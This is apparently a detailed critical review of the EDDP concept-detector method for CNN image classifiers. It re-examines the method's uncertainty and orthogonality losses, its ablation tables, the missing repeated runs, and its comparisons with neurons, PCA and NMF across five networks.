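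None of the three detectors is exactly at its decision boundary, though all are close. With thousands of detectors, some could remain far from their boundaries. Doumanoglou and colleagues write that their method is not technically restricted to small sets of detectors. The formula does apply to larger sets, but the description of the loss no longer fits them. They ran no experiments with more detectors than dimensions.

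The third point concerns all the networks in the study. The appendix explains that during training the patches do not move all the way. The method uses

x′ = x − κ·dx, with κ a random number between 0.1 and 0.5,

because this gave better results. When a common meeting place exists, such a move shrinks every reading's distance from its threshold by the factor 1 − κ. In the one-detector example, the distance falls from 2.4 to somewhere between 2.16 and 1.2, and the output falls from 0.92 to between 0.90 and 0.77. The detector still fires. No patch ever reaches a boundary unless it started there.

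So the loss as run is lower when the classifier is unsure, even though the detectors may still be confident. In a network like ResNet18, the class scores are linear in the embeddings. Suppose two classes compete and their scores differ by 6 on the original image. If the detectors are perfectly aligned, the scores are equal at the meeting place, so moving the patches halfway there leaves a difference of 3. The entropy is then about 0.28 bits, well short of the maximum of 1 bit. It would be higher if the meeting place lay beyond the classifier's region of uncertainty, on the side where the other class wins. Perfect alignment therefore does not necessarily minimise the loss that the researchers used.

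However, the partial move keeps the altered embeddings closer to real ones, which reduces the problem of moving a patch to hundreds of boundaries at once. Halfway along the constrained move, the example patch is at (1, 2), which has no negative entry for the ReLU to remove. This may be why the partial move worked better, though the researchers give no explanation.

### Target values for the losses

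CBE sums its losses with fixed weights, which the researchers chose with the help of Broden's labels. EDDP minimises only two of its losses and holds the others to target values.

| Loss | What it penalises | Treatment in training |
|---|---|---|
| Focal sparsity | Many detectors responding to one patch | Minimised, weight 2.6 |
| Uncertainty | Confident predictions after the move | Minimised, weight 0.25 |
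| Maximum activation | Weak responses | Target 0.8 |
| Maximum margin | Abrupt switches from "no" to "yes" | Target 5 or 6, depending on the network |
| Inactive classifier | Clusters that are too small | Target 0 |
| Excessively active classifier | Clusters that are too large | Target 0 |
| Filter-signal orthogonality | Detectors that read other concepts' signals | Target 0.01, in EDDP-C only |

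The optimisation uses an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique for minimising one quantity while keeping others within limits. Each limit has a multiplier λ that acts as an adjustable weight. In the usual form, the algorithm updates it at intervals by

λ ← max(0, λ + μ(L − target)),

where μ is a step size (unrelated to the exponent in the focal sparsity loss), and also adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. If the maximum activation loss is 0.9 and μ is 10, the multiplier rises by 1 at each update, and it goes on rising until the loss has come down to 0.8. A loss that stays below its target soon has a multiplier of zero and no longer affects training.

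The targets are easier to interpret than weights, but training does not always meet them. The filter-signal orthogonality loss, for example, settled at about twice its target of 0.01. Even when met, the maximum activation target of 0.8 bits guarantees only 20% coverage, because each uncovered patch adds more than 1 bit to the loss being averaged. The 86% coverage on ResNet18 must therefore come from how training proceeds rather than from the target itself.

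The targets still have to be chosen, and Doumanoglou and colleagues based theirs on their earlier work and preliminary experiments. They later varied the margin target on two networks. With 448 detectors on ResNet18, EDDP-U's label diversity score S2 stayed at about 32 for targets of 4, 5 and 6. With 1,120 detectors on EfficientNet, it was 23.0 at a target of 4, but 16.5 at 5 and 16.1 at 6. The main results use 5, so they probably understate what the method can do on EfficientNet. The experiment also shows that a user without labels could pick a poor target and be unable to use S2 to detect the problem.

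### A test with known directions

The true encoding directions in a real classifier are unknown, so Doumanoglou and colleagues first tried the method on synthetic data. They generated eight-dimensional embeddings from three concept signals and two distractors, and trained a classifier on the data. The five directions were between 63 and 78 degrees apart, and each had both positive and negative entries.

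They then trained three detectors with the constrained uncertainty loss and compared their readings with the true amounts of each concept, after subtracting the averages. The root-mean-square error was 0.06 with the filter-signal orthogonality loss and 0.31 without it. The detectors grouped the patches correctly in both cases, but without the orthogonality loss, the encoding directions calculated from their readings were further from the true ones, and so a poorer guide to adding or removing a concept.

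The researchers did not run PCA, NMF or k-means on this data because they could show in advance that none would recover the true directions. PCA's directions are perpendicular, and the true ones are not. NMF cannot represent directions with negative entries, and the cluster centres from k-means would point towards the positive part of the space. The argument is sound for these directions, but they were designed in a way that rules out the other methods.

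The test shows that the method can find the right answer when its assumptions hold. The data came from the same model that EDDP assumes, and eight dimensions left ample room for three detectors and two distractors. The test also probably exaggerates how much the orthogonality loss helps in real networks. Random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.35 in eight dimensions, compared with 0.04 in 512, so detectors in a large layer start out much closer to orthogonal. The researchers make the same point about high-dimensional layers and leave this loss out of EDDP-U.

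### Training stages and cost

Training EDDP-C has four stages:

1. Learn perpendicular detectors on standardised projections, as in CBE but with the unconstrained uncertainty loss in place of CBE's.
2. Remove both restrictions, add the focal sparsity and excessively active classifier losses, and continue training.
3. Compute initial encoding directions from the readings of the trained detectors.
4. Train detectors and encoding directions together, with the constrained uncertainty loss and the filter-signal orthogonality loss.

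For detectors trained without the constrained loss, the researchers compute the encoding directions afterwards, so EDDP-U does not need the joint training in stage 4.

Because of stage 1, the final detectors still depend on the older approach. They start from a perpendicular solution and move away from it, usually with a much lower learning rate. On ResNet18, the rate is 0.005 in stage 1, 0.00025 in stage 2 and 0.00005 in stage 4. If perpendicular directions are a poor starting point, the later stages may not escape it.

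The table gives the number of epochs, or passes through the data, for stages 1, 2 and 4. Stage 3 is a direct calculation. The last column multiplies the time limit for one stage by three stages and by the number of graphics processors (GPUs), so it is an upper bound.

| Network | Epochs in stages 1, 2 and 4 | GPUs | Time per stage | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 500, 2,500, 1,250 | One A10G | Under 2 hours | Under 6 |
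| VGG16 | 1,000, 1,000, 500 | Four A10G | Under 1 hour | Under 12 |
| EfficientNet | 800, 3,500, 1,750 | One RTX 4090 | Under 5 hours | Under 15 |
| ResNet50 | 1,300, 2,600, 1,300 | Four A10G | Under 10 hours | Under 120 |
| Inception-v3 | 1,500, 3,000, 1,500 | Four A10G | Under 13 hours | Under 156 |

These are modest amounts of computing, and the A10G and RTX 4090 each have just 24 GB of memory. The computing required rises steeply for the two networks with 2,048 dimensions, where the largest sets also have 2,048 detectors. Each run produces detectors for one layer of one network, so a different layer or a different number of detectors requires another run.

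## What the uncertainty loss changes

Doumanoglou and colleagues measured the effect of the uncertainty loss by training detectors with and without it on three of the five networks. They used 448 detectors on ResNet18, 1,120 on EfficientNet and 1,792 on ResNet50. Each set has seven eighths as many detectors as the layer has dimensions, so the boundaries meet in more than one point and the loss can still constrain the directions.

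### With and without the loss

The table gives the results for the unconstrained loss and detectors at any angle. S2 is the label diversity score. M is the CLIP-based distance between a detector's most confident patches, and a lower M is better.

| Network | Uncertainty loss | Coverage | Redundancy | Precision | Recall | AP | S2 | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Without | 0.85 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 29.0 | 6.64 |
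| ResNet18 | With | 0.86 | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 32.1 | 6.64 |
| EfficientNet | Without | 0.85 | 1.57 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 16.0 | 6.68 |
| EfficientNet | With | 0.85 | 1.61 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 16.5 | 6.73 |
| ResNet50 | Without | 0.83 | 2.42 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 30.8 | 6.10 |
| ResNet50 | With | 0.85 | 2.47 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 34.2 | 6.24 |

The clearest improvement is on ResNet50, where AP rises by a quarter. Precision and recall also both rise, which changing the thresholds alone would rarely achieve. On ResNet18, S2 rises by 11% and little else changes. The changes on EfficientNet are small and mixed.

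Coverage hardly changes, and there is little reason to expect it to. Unlike CBE, EDDP also moves the patches on which no detector fires, so its loss does not penalise gaps in coverage in the same way.

Redundancy rises by 2% to 3% on each network. On ResNet50 the increase comes entirely from the extra coverage, since the number of detectors per covered patch falls slightly, from 2.92 to 2.91.

The researchers ran the same comparison with perpendicular detectors, which makes six comparisons in all. Their summary of the six is accurate on some points:

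- AP rises in all six, and so does S1, the sum of the detectors' IoUs.
- They describe precision as consistently improved, but it rises in only four. On ResNet18 it is the same to two decimals in both comparisons.
- S2 rises in five. It falls slightly, from 26.4 to 26.1, for perpendicular detectors on ResNet18.
- They write that redundancy can get slightly worse. This happens only when the detectors are free to take any angle. With perpendicular detectors it falls on all three networks, most on ResNet50 (from 3.44 to 3.31).
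- They write that coverage may improve. It does in two comparisons, and in one it falls from 0.89 to 0.88.

The summary leaves out recall, which falls on EfficientNet, and M, which gets worse in four of the six comparisons. M worsens most, from 6.10 to 6.24, in the ResNet50 comparison where precision improves most. Precision and M are both meant to measure whether a detector responds to a single concept. They may disagree because M is calculated only from each detector's most confident images.

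### The missing error bars

The paper reports precision, recall, F1 and AP with a ± value, such as 0.52 ± 0.18 for AP on ResNet18. This value is the standard deviation across the detectors in one set, and it shows that some detectors are much better than others. It does not measure how much the average would change if the researchers trained the set again with the patches in a different order. They report no repeated runs for these comparisons, and they give no ± values for coverage, redundancy, S1, S2 or M.

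The spread across detectors does allow a rough check. If the 448 detectors on ResNet18 were independent samples, the standard error of the difference between the two average APs would be

√((0.18² + 0.19²)/448) ≈ 0.012,

which is more than the reported gain of 0.01. For ResNet50 the same calculation gives about 0.005, far less than the gain of 0.08. However, training adjusts all the detectors in a set together, so one lucky or unlucky run could shift them all at once, and this calculation would miss it.

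The paper's appendix contains something closer to a repeated run, though the researchers did not intend it. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained full-size sets with both the constrained and unconstrained losses, adding the filter-signal orthogonality loss each time. The constrained and unconstrained losses are identical for a full-size set, which has as many independent detectors as dimensions. If the detectors and encoding directions in these sets are independent, any difference in the scores must come from something other than the loss definition, such as chance or numerical error.

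The next table shows how much adding the uncertainty loss to the smaller sets changes each score. The figures in brackets are the differences between the two equivalent full-size sets.

| Score | ResNet18 | EfficientNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | +0.01 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | +0.02 (0.01) |
| Redundancy | +0.03 (0.02) | +0.04 (0.03) | +0.05 (0.07) |
| Precision | 0.00 (0.01) | +0.02 (0.00) | +0.03 (0.00) |
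| Recall | 0.00 (0.01) | −0.02 (0.00) | +0.04 (0.00) |
| AP | +0.01 (0.01) | +0.01 (0.00) | +0.08 (0.02) |
| S2 | +3.07 (0.72) | +0.52 (0.02) | +3.36 (0.89) |
| M | 0.00 (0.01) | +0.05 (0.02) | +0.14 (0.00) |

The changes in redundancy are about the same size as the differences between equivalent sets, so they are not good evidence that the loss makes detectors overlap more. The AP change on ResNet18 is also about that small, so it is not good evidence of an effect either. The S2 gains on ResNet18 and ResNet50 and the AP gain on ResNet50 are about four times the bracketed figures, and these results are the most likely to recur if the experiment is repeated.

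The bracketed figures probably understate the variation between complete runs, because both sets seem to have started from the same partly trained detectors. The figures also differ by network. On VGG16, which is not in the table, the two equivalent sets have precisions of 0.59 and 0.62 and S1 values of 28.6 and 33.9.

AP rose in all six comparisons, which is also evidence that the loss has an effect. If it had none and the comparisons were independent, all six would rise by chance about once in 64 tries. But the detectors at free angles continue from perpendicular ones, so the six comparisons are closer to three independent ones, which would all rise by chance once in eight tries.

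Repeated runs would have been feasible, at least on ResNet18, where the two training stages that EDDP-U needs together take under four hours. Five runs with the loss and five without would have taken less than 40 hours on one GPU.

### The constrained version

EDDP-C restricts the move to the encoding directions, aiming to find concepts that influence the prediction more. On ResNet18, its coverage (0.86), redundancy (1.33) and precision (0.82) are all close to those of EDDP-U. Its AP is 0.49, lower than the 0.52 of the set trained without an uncertainty loss. On EfficientNet, EDDP-C and the set trained without that loss have nearly the same results. Both have a coverage of 0.85 and a precision of 0.74, and EDDP-C has an AP of 0.39 against 0.38. Its redundancy is slightly lower, at 1.54.

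The differences are much larger on ResNet50, but EDDP-C also includes the filter-signal orthogonality loss, which trains each detector not to respond to the encoding directions of other concepts. The appendix separates the two losses.

| Losses on ResNet50 | Coverage | Redundancy | Precision | Recall | AP | S1 | S2 | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty loss | 0.83 | 2.42 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 157.5 | 30.8 | 6.10 |
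| Unconstrained (EDDP-U) | 0.85 | 2.47 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 162.9 | 34.2 | 6.24 |
| Constrained only | 0.83 | 2.61 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 164.8 | 30.6 | 6.27 |
| Unconstrained and orthogonality | 0.89 | 2.66 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 109.4 | 36.5 | 6.55 |
| Constrained and orthogonality (EDDP-C) | 0.88 | 2.62 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 113.9 | 36.7 | 6.50 |

The constrained loss alone leaves coverage and S2 about where they were without any uncertainty loss. Both rise once training includes the orthogonality loss, which is why coverage is 0.05 higher and S2 nearly 6 higher in the last row than in the first. They rise about as much with the unconstrained version of the uncertainty loss. The orthogonality loss also lowers S1 by nearly a third and worsens M. About half of the gain in AP appears with the constrained loss alone.

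In the main text, Doumanoglou and colleagues credit the constrained loss with the higher S2 on ResNet50. In the appendix, where they discuss the effect of the orthogonality loss, they call the higher S2 an interesting exception because that loss usually makes detectors less interpretable. The ResNet18 results fit the usual pattern, with AP falling from 0.52 with the constrained loss alone to 0.49 with both. They did not train a set of detectors with the orthogonality loss and no uncertainty loss, so it is unclear whether both are needed to improve ResNet50's scores.

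### The effect of dropping orthogonality

EDDP also differs from the earlier methods in letting its detectors take any angle. Doumanoglou and colleagues measured this effect on ResNet18 and EfficientNet without the uncertainty loss. They then added the focal sparsity loss, which penalises patches that belong to several clusters, and the excessively active classifier loss, which limits the size of each cluster.

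| Network | Detectors | Coverage | Redundancy | Precision | Recall | AP | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Perpendicular | 0.89 | 2.25 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 54.3 | 26.4 |
| ResNet18 | Any angle | 0.86 | 1.09 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 40.9 | 19.1 |
| ResNet18 | + focal sparsity | 0.83 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 39.3 | 25.4 |
| ResNet18 | + size limit | 0.85 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 47.1 | 29.0 |
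| EfficientNet | Perpendicular | 0.90 | 3.36 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 46.9 | 14.4 |
| EfficientNet | Any angle | 0.84 | 1.29 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 19.5 | 13.3 |
| EfficientNet | + focal sparsity | 0.86 | 1.59 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 25.4 | 14.1 |
| EfficientNet | + size limit | 0.85 | 1.57 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 28.7 | 16.0 |

Dropping orthogonality has much larger effects than the uncertainty loss. On ResNet18, it halves redundancy and raises precision from 0.71 to 0.88, while recall falls from 0.30 to 0.18. Thresholds probably explain part of this change, because stricter thresholds would have a similar effect and the same step replaces the shared threshold and margin with separate ones for each detector. But AP, which does not depend on thresholds, also rises, from 0.47 to 0.54.

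Part of that rise could come from a change of labels. S2 falls by more than a quarter, so the freed detectors cover fewer concepts well. If those concepts are common or easy, AP goes up without any detector getting better at its old task. The amount of training may also matter. On ResNet18, the listed settings are 500 epochs for the perpendicular stage and another 2,500 after it, and the paper does not mention extra training for the perpendicular sets in this comparison.

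For EfficientNet, average precision-at-threshold, recall and F1 all improve when the detectors are freed, yet S1 falls by more than half. S1 counts every detector, but the other averages may leave out detectors that rarely fire, although the paper defines these averages over the whole set. If they do leave out some detectors, part of the gain in precision comes from excluding them.

The two added losses mainly restore diversity. On ResNet18, focal sparsity raises S2 from 19.1 to 25.4, and the size limit takes it to 29.0, above the perpendicular set's score. The size limit also raises recall on both networks, which is unexpected because it restricts how much of a common concept one detector can find. It may raise recall by stopping a few detectors from taking patches that others could use. Neither loss brings S1 back to its earlier level.

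Doumanoglou and colleagues conclude that detectors at free angles are more diverse than perpendicular ones, but this holds only when both losses are used. With neither loss, or with focal sparsity alone, the free-angle detectors have a lower S2 than the perpendicular ones on both networks.

How much of the total improvement comes from the uncertainty loss depends on the network and the score. On ResNet18, S2 rises by 5.7 from the perpendicular set without the loss to the finished EDDP-U set, and 3.1 of that comes in the last step, when the uncertainty loss is added. On EfficientNet, the loss brings only 0.5 of a total rise of 2.1. It contributes nothing to the precision gain on ResNet18 and almost nothing to the large drops in redundancy.

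On ResNet50, by contrast, free angles and the two added losses together lower AP from 0.35 to 0.32, and the uncertainty loss then raises it to 0.40. The net gain therefore depends entirely on the uncertainty loss.

### The old uncertainty loss and the new one

CBE already used the classifier's uncertainty, but its loss moved a patch only to the boundaries of the detectors that fired. To compare the two losses, Doumanoglou and colleagues replaced this loss with the new unconstrained one and changed nothing else in CBE. The detector sets were full-size, with 512 detectors on ResNet18 and 2,048 on ResNet50.

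| Method | ResNet18 S1 | ResNet18 S2 | ResNet50 S1 | ResNet50 S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIBE | 60.93 | 28.39 | 124.73 | 18.47 |
| CBE | 69.43 | 31.53 | 131.73 | 26.94 |
| CBE with the new loss | 67.30 | 32.16 | 158.76 | 33.02 |
| EDDP-U | 52.51 | 37.78 | 209.20 | 33.04 |
| EDDP-C | 50.29 | 36.99 | 126.46 | 35.98 |

The new loss improves three of the four scores. On ResNet50, S1 rises by 20.5% and S2 by 22.6%. On ResNet18, S2 rises by 2% and S1 falls by 3%, but changes this small could easily be due to chance.

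It is difficult to explain the ResNet50 gain by a better fit between the detectors and the classifier. In a full-size set all the boundaries meet at a single point x*, so the partial move used in training gives

x′ = x − κ(x − x*) = (1 − κ)x + κx*.

Each patch becomes a blend of itself and one fixed embedding, so the loss can affect the directions only through the position of x*. This influence may be enough to steer training towards a better solution, but it is a much weaker link to the classifier than the name "uncertainty region alignment" suggests.

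The baselines on ResNet50 may also be weak. The UIBE and CBE scores are identical to those Doumanoglou and colleagues published in 2024, when they reused loss weights tuned on ResNet18. In the newer experiments, a set of 1,792 perpendicular detectors with target values for its losses but no uncertainty loss has an S2 of 29.4, compared with 18.5 for UIBE and 26.9 for CBE, although the set is smaller. Better control of the ordinary clustering losses can evidently produce a gain as large as the one from the new uncertainty loss.

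EDDP's other changes have mixed effects on S1. Compared with CBE, EDDP-U raises S1 by 58.8% on ResNet50 but lowers it by 24% on ResNet18, to below UIBE's score. The limit on cluster size is a plausible cause of the drop, since it prevents detectors from outlining large concepts such as sky. S2 rises on both networks, but on ResNet50 CBE with the new loss already matches EDDP-U (33.02 against 33.04).

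This comparison can use only S1 and S2. The paper does not give coverage, redundancy, precision or AP for CBE, so we do not know whether the old loss, which does encourage coverage, left fewer patches without a detector.

### How much the margin target matters

A lower margin target demands a wider gap between a detector's negative and positive outputs. With targets of 4, 5 and 6, both versions of EDDP had coverage of 0.85 or 0.86 on ResNet18 and EfficientNet. Redundancy stayed between 1.27 and 1.33 on ResNet18 and between 1.52 and 1.61 on EfficientNet. On each network, this range is about twice the change in redundancy that came with the uncertainty loss.

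AP is more sensitive to the target. For EDDP-U on ResNet18, it falls from 0.54 at a target of 4 to 0.53 at 5 and 0.52 at 6, so changing the target by 1 affects AP as much as the uncertainty loss does. On EfficientNet, lowering the target from 5 to 4 raises AP from 0.39 to 0.42 and S1 from 31.4 to 37.5. It also raises S2 by 6.5, about twelve times the gain from the uncertainty loss on that network.

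EDDP-C shows nearly the same jump on EfficientNet, with S2 rising from 16.4 to 22.3. This is weak confirmation, because EDDP-C starts from detectors already trained with the unconstrained loss. The sudden rise between 5 and 4, after almost no change between 6 and 5, could mean that training on EfficientNet can reach quite different solutions. Repeated runs would be especially useful on this network.

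The researchers compared training with and without the uncertainty loss only at their standard targets (5 for ResNet18 and EfficientNet, 6 for ResNet50). At a target of 4, EfficientNet's detectors might reach a similar S2 without the loss, or the loss might help more than it does at 5. Since 4 was the lowest target they tried, the best target for EfficientNet may be below 4.

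## Comparison across five networks and against other detectors

Doumanoglou and colleagues compared EDDP with single neurons, PCA and NMF on the last convolutional layer of five networks. ResNet18 classifies scenes, ResNet50 classifies actions, and EfficientNet, Inception-v3 and VGG16 classify ImageNet objects. For each network, the researchers learned sets of detectors in three sizes, equal to 75%, 87.5% and 100% of the number of dimensions in the layer.

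The table gives results for the middle size, which is 448 detectors on ResNet18 and VGG16, 1,120 on EfficientNet, and 1,792 on Inception-v3 and ResNet50. The neuron results always use the full set of 512, 1,280 or 2,048 neurons. EfficientNet has no NMF results because some outputs of the layer used are negative.

| Network | Score | Neurons | PCA | NMF | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
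| ResNet18 | Coverage | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| | Redundancy | 1.79 | 8.89 | 1.79 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| | Precision | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| | AP | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| EfficientNet | Coverage | 0.51 | 0.67 | – | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| | Redundancy | 5.44 | 24.70 | – | 1.61 | 1.54 |
| | Precision | 0.56 | 0.28 | – | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | AP | 0.29 | 0.19 | – | 0.39 | 0.39 |
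| Inception-v3 | Coverage | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| | Redundancy | 10.29 | 33.26 | 7.71 | 2.96 | 2.19 |
| | Precision | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| | AP | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| VGG16 | Coverage | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| | Redundancy | 2.12 | 8.91 | 1.44 | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| | Precision | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| | AP | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
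| ResNet50 | Coverage | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| | Redundancy | 11.18 | 36.06 | 6.02 | 2.47 | 2.62 |
| | Precision | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| | AP | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

EDDP has the highest coverage and the lowest redundancy on every network. It covers 82% to 90% of the patches, compared with 42% to 64% for neurons and NMF. On every network except VGG16, EDDP-U also beats the better of neurons and NMF by 0.14 to 0.26 in precision and by at least 0.10 in AP. The equivalent full-size sets differed by at most 0.02 in AP, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

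Recall is low for every method. On ResNet18, a typical EDDP-U detector finds 22% of the patches that have its label, and a typical NMF detector finds 21%. The difference between methods is large only on Inception-v3, where recall is 33% for EDDP-U and 17% for neurons.

Most of this lead remains without the uncertainty loss. On ResNet18 and EfficientNet, the sets trained without it score far above neurons and NMF in coverage, precision and AP. On ResNet50, the set trained without it also has a large lead in coverage and precision, but its AP of 0.32 is barely above NMF's 0.30, so the AP lead there depends on the uncertainty loss.

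Adding detectors hardly affects EDDP's coverage. On ResNet18, increasing the number of detectors from 384 to 512 leaves EDDP-U's coverage at 0.86 and its redundancy at about 1.3, because each detector fires less often. The extra detectors add variety, raising S2 from 28.0 to 37.8, while PCA's S2 stays at 5.6 at every size. In each of the three EDDP-U sets, about one patch in seven activates no detector, and Doumanoglou and colleagues do not examine what those patches show.

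### Redundancy and the threshold rule

Redundancy is the sum of the detectors' firing rates, and for the baselines a fixed rule sets those rates. Neurons and NMF factors are supposed to fire on their top 0.5% of patches, so their redundancy should grow with the number of detectors. This helps explain why the redundancy gap looks largest on the wide layers, such as 2.96 for EDDP-U against 10.29 for neurons on Inception-v3. The next table multiplies the number of detectors by the quantile and gives the reported redundancy in brackets. It uses 2% for PCA, for reasons explained below.

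| Network | Neurons at 0.5% | NMF at 0.5% | PCA at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.56 (1.79) | 2.24 (1.79) | 8.96 (8.89) |
| EfficientNet | 6.40 (5.44) | – | 22.40 (24.70) |
| Inception-v3 | 10.24 (10.29) | 8.96 (7.71) | 35.84 (33.26) |
| VGG16 | 2.56 (2.12) | 2.24 (1.44) | 8.96 (8.91) |
| ResNet50 | 10.24 (11.18) | 8.96 (6.02) | 35.84 (36.06) |

The rule explains most of the variation between networks, because wider layers have more detectors.

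NMF fits the prediction less well, with reported values 14% to 36% below it, possibly because many NMF scores are exactly zero. If a factor is zero on more than 99.5% of the patches, its threshold is zero and it fires on fewer than 0.5% of them. This would happen more often as the number of factors grows. It might therefore explain why NMF's redundancy falls between the small and middle sizes on all four networks, although the rule predicts a rise. On ResNet50, redundancy drops from 9.07 to 6.02. But the 9.07 for the smaller set is above the predicted 7.68, so zeros can't fully explain the poor fit.

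For PCA, Doumanoglou and colleagues state a quantile of 0.2 and attribute it to *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* (Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). All fifteen PCA sets show the mismatch noted earlier for Inception-v3. Their average firing rates are between 1.9% and 2.2%, so the experiments almost certainly used 0.02. The simplest explanation is a misplaced decimal point in the description.

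A 2% firing rate limits precision because many of the dataset's labels are rare. If a label applies to 0.5% of the patches, a detector that fires on 2% of them cannot have a precision above 0.25, however good its direction. PCA's precision of 0.16 to 0.28 is therefore partly due to the threshold. PCA also has the lowest AP on every network, which is better evidence that its directions are poor concept detectors, because AP does not depend on the threshold.

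EDDP learns its thresholds, so its redundancy reflects training, but its settings also have some effect. The minimum cluster size is 400 patches on ResNet18 and 920 on ResNet50. For full-size sets, these minimums account for a redundancy of about 0.07 on ResNet18 and 0.45 on ResNet50. The reported values are 1.28 and 3.15, so the minimum cluster size explains only a small part of the difference between the two networks.

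### Coverage and independent firing

A set that fires more often has more chances to cover a patch, so coverage is easier to judge against the redundancy that produced it. Suppose the detectors fired independently of one another, with firing rates r₁, …, r_I. The chance that none of them fires on a patch would be

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_I) ≈ exp(−(r₁ + … + r_I)),

where the approximation holds because every rate is small. The sum in the exponent is the redundancy, so the expected coverage is 1 − exp(−redundancy). This comparison is not in the paper but uses only its published figures. The table gives the observed coverage, with the expected value in brackets.

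| Network | Neurons | PCA | NMF | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.49 (0.83) | 0.75 (1.00) | 0.51 (0.83) | 0.86 (0.73) | 0.86 (0.74) |
| EfficientNet | 0.51 (1.00) | 0.67 (1.00) | – | 0.85 (0.80) | 0.85 (0.79) |
| Inception-v3 | 0.63 (1.00) | 0.68 (1.00) | 0.64 (1.00) | 0.90 (0.95) | 0.86 (0.89) |
| VGG16 | 0.58 (0.88) | 0.67 (1.00) | 0.50 (0.76) | 0.84 (0.74) | 0.82 (0.70) |
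| ResNet50 | 0.50 (1.00) | 0.72 (1.00) | 0.42 (1.00) | 0.85 (0.92) | 0.88 (0.93) |

On every network, the baselines cover far fewer patches than they would if their detectors fired independently, because the detectors fire repeatedly on the same patches and miss others. On ResNet50, NMF's detectors fire six times per patch on average, but 58% of patches set off none, so each covered patch sets off about 14 on average. EDDP covers more patches than independent firing would on three networks and slightly fewer on the two widest layers.

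Overly strict thresholds for the baselines therefore do not explain EDDP's lead in coverage. Neurons and NMF fire often enough that they would cover at least three quarters of the patches if their firings were spread at random. Firing rates are closest on VGG16, where NMF averages 1.44 firings per patch and covers 0.50 of the patches, while EDDP-U averages 1.35 and covers 0.84.

The baselines probably cluster on the same patches because patch embeddings differ in length. A patch from a prominent object can produce high values in many neurons, while a patch of blank wall produces low values in nearly all of them, so a threshold based on each neuron's top values selects the same prominent patches for many neurons.

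EDDP's losses include terms that promote spread and the baselines have no such terms, so its better coverage shows that its training achieves its aim. AP is a more independent test of the directions. Independent firing also isn't an ideal, since some patches show several concepts at once.

### The tie on VGG16

On VGG16, NMF has higher precision than EDDP-U with 448 detectors (0.62 against 0.59) and lower precision with 384 (0.60 against 0.61). Their AP scores are within 0.01 at both sizes. Two equivalent EDDP sets on this network differed by 0.03 in precision, so NMF and EDDP-U are tied here.

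EDDP ties with the neurons on this network because it does worse here than on the others. EDDP-U's precision is 0.59, compared with at least 0.76 on the other networks. The neurons' precision is 0.58, the same as on Inception-v3 and higher than on ResNet50.

Over half of EDDP-U's 448 detectors evidently respond to only a few object parts. Of the 333 that pass the 0.04 IoU cut-off, 237 are labelled as object parts, and these share just 13 labels, or about 18 detectors per label. NMF has only 43 part detectors, also with 13 labels, and its detectors cover slightly more labels overall (82 against 76). EDDP-U detectors that share a label could respond to that part in different animals, which Broden does not distinguish, or they could divide the same part arbitrarily.

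The CLIP-based score M somewhat supports the more favourable reading (6.93 for EDDP-U against 7.44 for NMF), but it covers only each detector's most confident patches.

Training time may also matter, since the second stage ran for only 1,000 epochs on VGG16 and at least 2,500 on each of the other networks. However, UIBE and CBE also gained least on VGG16 in the earlier papers, which used a version with batch normalisation, so the difficulty might instead come from the architecture.

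### The largest set on Inception-v3

EDDP-C reaches its highest coverage, 0.93, with 2,048 detectors on Inception-v3, but this is one of its weakest sets. Compared with the 1,792-detector set, redundancy rises from 2.19 to 3.98, precision falls from 0.89 to 0.75, and AP falls from 0.62 to 0.38. Recall falls to 0.16, slightly below the neurons' 0.17. EDDP-U does not show this drop in quality.

As for ResNet50, the appendix separates the effects of the constrained loss and the orthogonality loss.

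| Losses, 2,048 detectors | Coverage | Redundancy | Precision | Recall | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained (EDDP-U) | 0.86 | 2.36 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Constrained only | 0.90 | 4.85 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Unconstrained and orthogonality | 0.92 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Constrained and orthogonality (EDDP-C) | 0.93 | 3.98 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

The fall in recall and most of the fall in AP appear with the orthogonality loss. The rise in redundancy is harder to explain, because it also appears with the constrained loss alone. In a full-size set with independent directions, the two uncertainty losses are mathematically the same, so switching between them should not double the redundancy.

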